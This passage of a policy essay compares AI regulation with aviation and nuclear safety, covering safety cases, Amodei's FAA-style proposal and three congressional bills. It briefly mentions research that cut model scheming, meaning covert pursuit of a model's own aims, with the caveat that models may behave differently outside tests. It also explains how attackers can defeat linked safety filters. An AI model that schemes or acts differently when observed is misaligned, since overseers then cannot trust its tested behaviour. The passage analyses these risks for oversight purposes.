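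A better defence of developers' reliance on tests is that they have little else. Engine designers know which choices make an engine safe, but nobody knows which training choices reliably make a model honest. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods may not work on such uncertain systems. Their own example, on deception and weapons, adds evidence from training and from monitoring after release, but relies on much of the same AI research. It still improves on a case based only on final tests, because a regulator could see from it where a developer had ignored an early warning.

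Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort what people believe, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod review gives Greenblatt's worry some support, since people whose job is to argue that something is safe may stop looking for reasons it isn't. A separate team could write the case against release.

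AI developers have so far adopted only part of the safety case approach used in nuclear power. A nuclear safety case must show that risk stays below a set limit, and a regulator can reject it if the argument is weak. A developer that writes a safety case under its own framework has no such limit or regulator. No AI safety case has yet faced a disaster or a hostile regulator, so we don't know how much these omissions will matter in practice.

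### Amodei's aviation model

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a regulator with the power to reject frontier models. He compares these models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He bases the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States.

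The compulsory tests he wants for large models would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three, but not discrimination. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. A government agency could do the testing itself, or it could authorise and inspect private evaluators.

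Amodei says he did not ask for this earlier because the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024, and a fixed list of requirements could have made companies spend 95% of their compliance effort on things that hardly mattered. He had seen the same problem in Anthropic's own safety policy. He says the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, among other evidence, has since made the risks clear. He thinks stricter rules may be necessary if AI systems come to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft.

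Amodei has reservations about the regulators he holds up as models. He complains that US and European drug regulators typically take seven to eight years to approve a drug, and he wants them to move faster as AI speeds up medicine. He treats AI differently because he fears too much caution about its products and too little about AI itself. But much of the protection in drug approval comes from slow trials, and a model that spent even one year in testing would be well behind its rivals by release.

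Anthropic also has a stake in the design of its own regulator, as Hashim's criticism of its October draft bill suggests. But the company acknowledges that its plans for making society resilient to loss of control are "less developed", on a policy page that shares the essay's title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It is still researching how to detect and shut down systems that act outside their developers' control.

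OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before the essay. The Institute for Security and Technology's review of that proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that it described how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it described the measurement methods, the risk thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessments. Anthropic's plan leaves more to the states, but it needs the same methods and thresholds. The FAA had decades to develop its own.

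The two companies may not differ on state law after all, since The Next Web reported that Anthropic's October draft would also have overridden some state laws.

### Approval schemes in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare how three proposals before Congress on 4 December would work. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to aviation, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies. Under his bill, independent verification organisations would do the testing.

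The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Models would have to meet government safety standards, as ARI and its allies had asked in September. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

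The SAFE AI Act also requires tests before a company uses a model internally. Nuclear power is a better guide than aviation here, because a nuclear regulator oversees the reactor whether or not anyone buys the electricity.

The FRONTIER Act, which relies on licensed verifiers, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). A single violation lasting a year could cost a developer $365 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois.

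Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Eighteen months is a long time in AI development, but it leaves little time to build an inspectorate. Without trained inspectors, the Secretary would have to rely heavily on what the developer chose to report when using the emergency power.

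### What the older regulators have

Aviation and nuclear regulators can draw on records of failure. Verma and Williams attribute the safety of existing reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, staff training and government oversight. Many of the rules came from accidents. Aircraft carry flight recorders, and American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976. AI regulators have the 2026 break-ins and a few similar cases, most of which developers found late.

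Aircraft designs are also fairly stable. The FAA approves a particular design, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. An AI developer may replace a model every couple of months, while its customers keep connecting the model to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes require new approval.

Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. An AI regulator would probably face frequent software changes and rely on the developer's staff even more than the FAA relied on Boeing's.

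Agreed tolerances are the third advantage. US aviation guidance says that a failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could show this by testing alone. It would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft 750 years at 4,000 hours a year each. Engineers argue from independent backups instead:

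$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(A\text{ fails}) \times P(B\text{ fails, given that }A\text{ has failed})$$

If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and nothing links their failures, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The same reasoning is risky for AI safeguards because their failures can be linked. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests would together miss 0.01% if they were independent. If the trick that beats the first always beats the second, they still miss 1%. Attackers look for such tricks, which are easier to find when a company builds both filters from the same model.

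Engineers in other industries grade protective systems by safety integrity level. Khlaaf and Myers West list four levels, the lowest cutting risk by a factor of 10 to 100 and the highest by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That is at least a tenfold reduction, the minimum for the lowest level, and it counts only if the models behave the same outside the tests.

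British regulators also use a more flexible standard, which requires a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The company can stop when the cost of a further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. Feakins and colleagues note that this standard is hard to apply to existential catastrophe because the possible harm seems infinite.

Even a finite figure is hard to use. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $1.25 million each. The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly ten times that. If the safeguard lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves 8 lives on average, at $1.25 billion each. The safeguard is well worth its price in the first case and far too expensive in the second, but nobody can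 currently measure which case applies.

### How much adjustment the controls need

Kierans and colleagues use the term "integrationist" for the view that AI developers could adopt existing controls with little change, and they associate it with bodies such as NIST. They contrast this view with research by Rismani and colleagues, who found that hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices reveal problems in machine learning but need continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Kierans and colleagues prefer to match each tool to the type of harm.

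The integrationist view is right about much of a developer's ordinary work. Protecting model weights, controlling who can change a system, logging incidents and practising shutdowns all resemble tasks that other industries already do. Aviation software standards also require documents that trace each requirement through the code to a test. A developer could do this for its filters, monitors and access controls, whose requirements can be written down.

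A requirement that an AI model not deceive users can't be traced to the model's code, because no line of code corresponds to it. Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they use AI in their plants. Verma and Williams found only limited attempts to write safety cases for AI in industries like nuclear power, and those dealt with hypothetical systems. They expect that traditional safety cases will have difficulty providing the certainty that nuclear regulators require.
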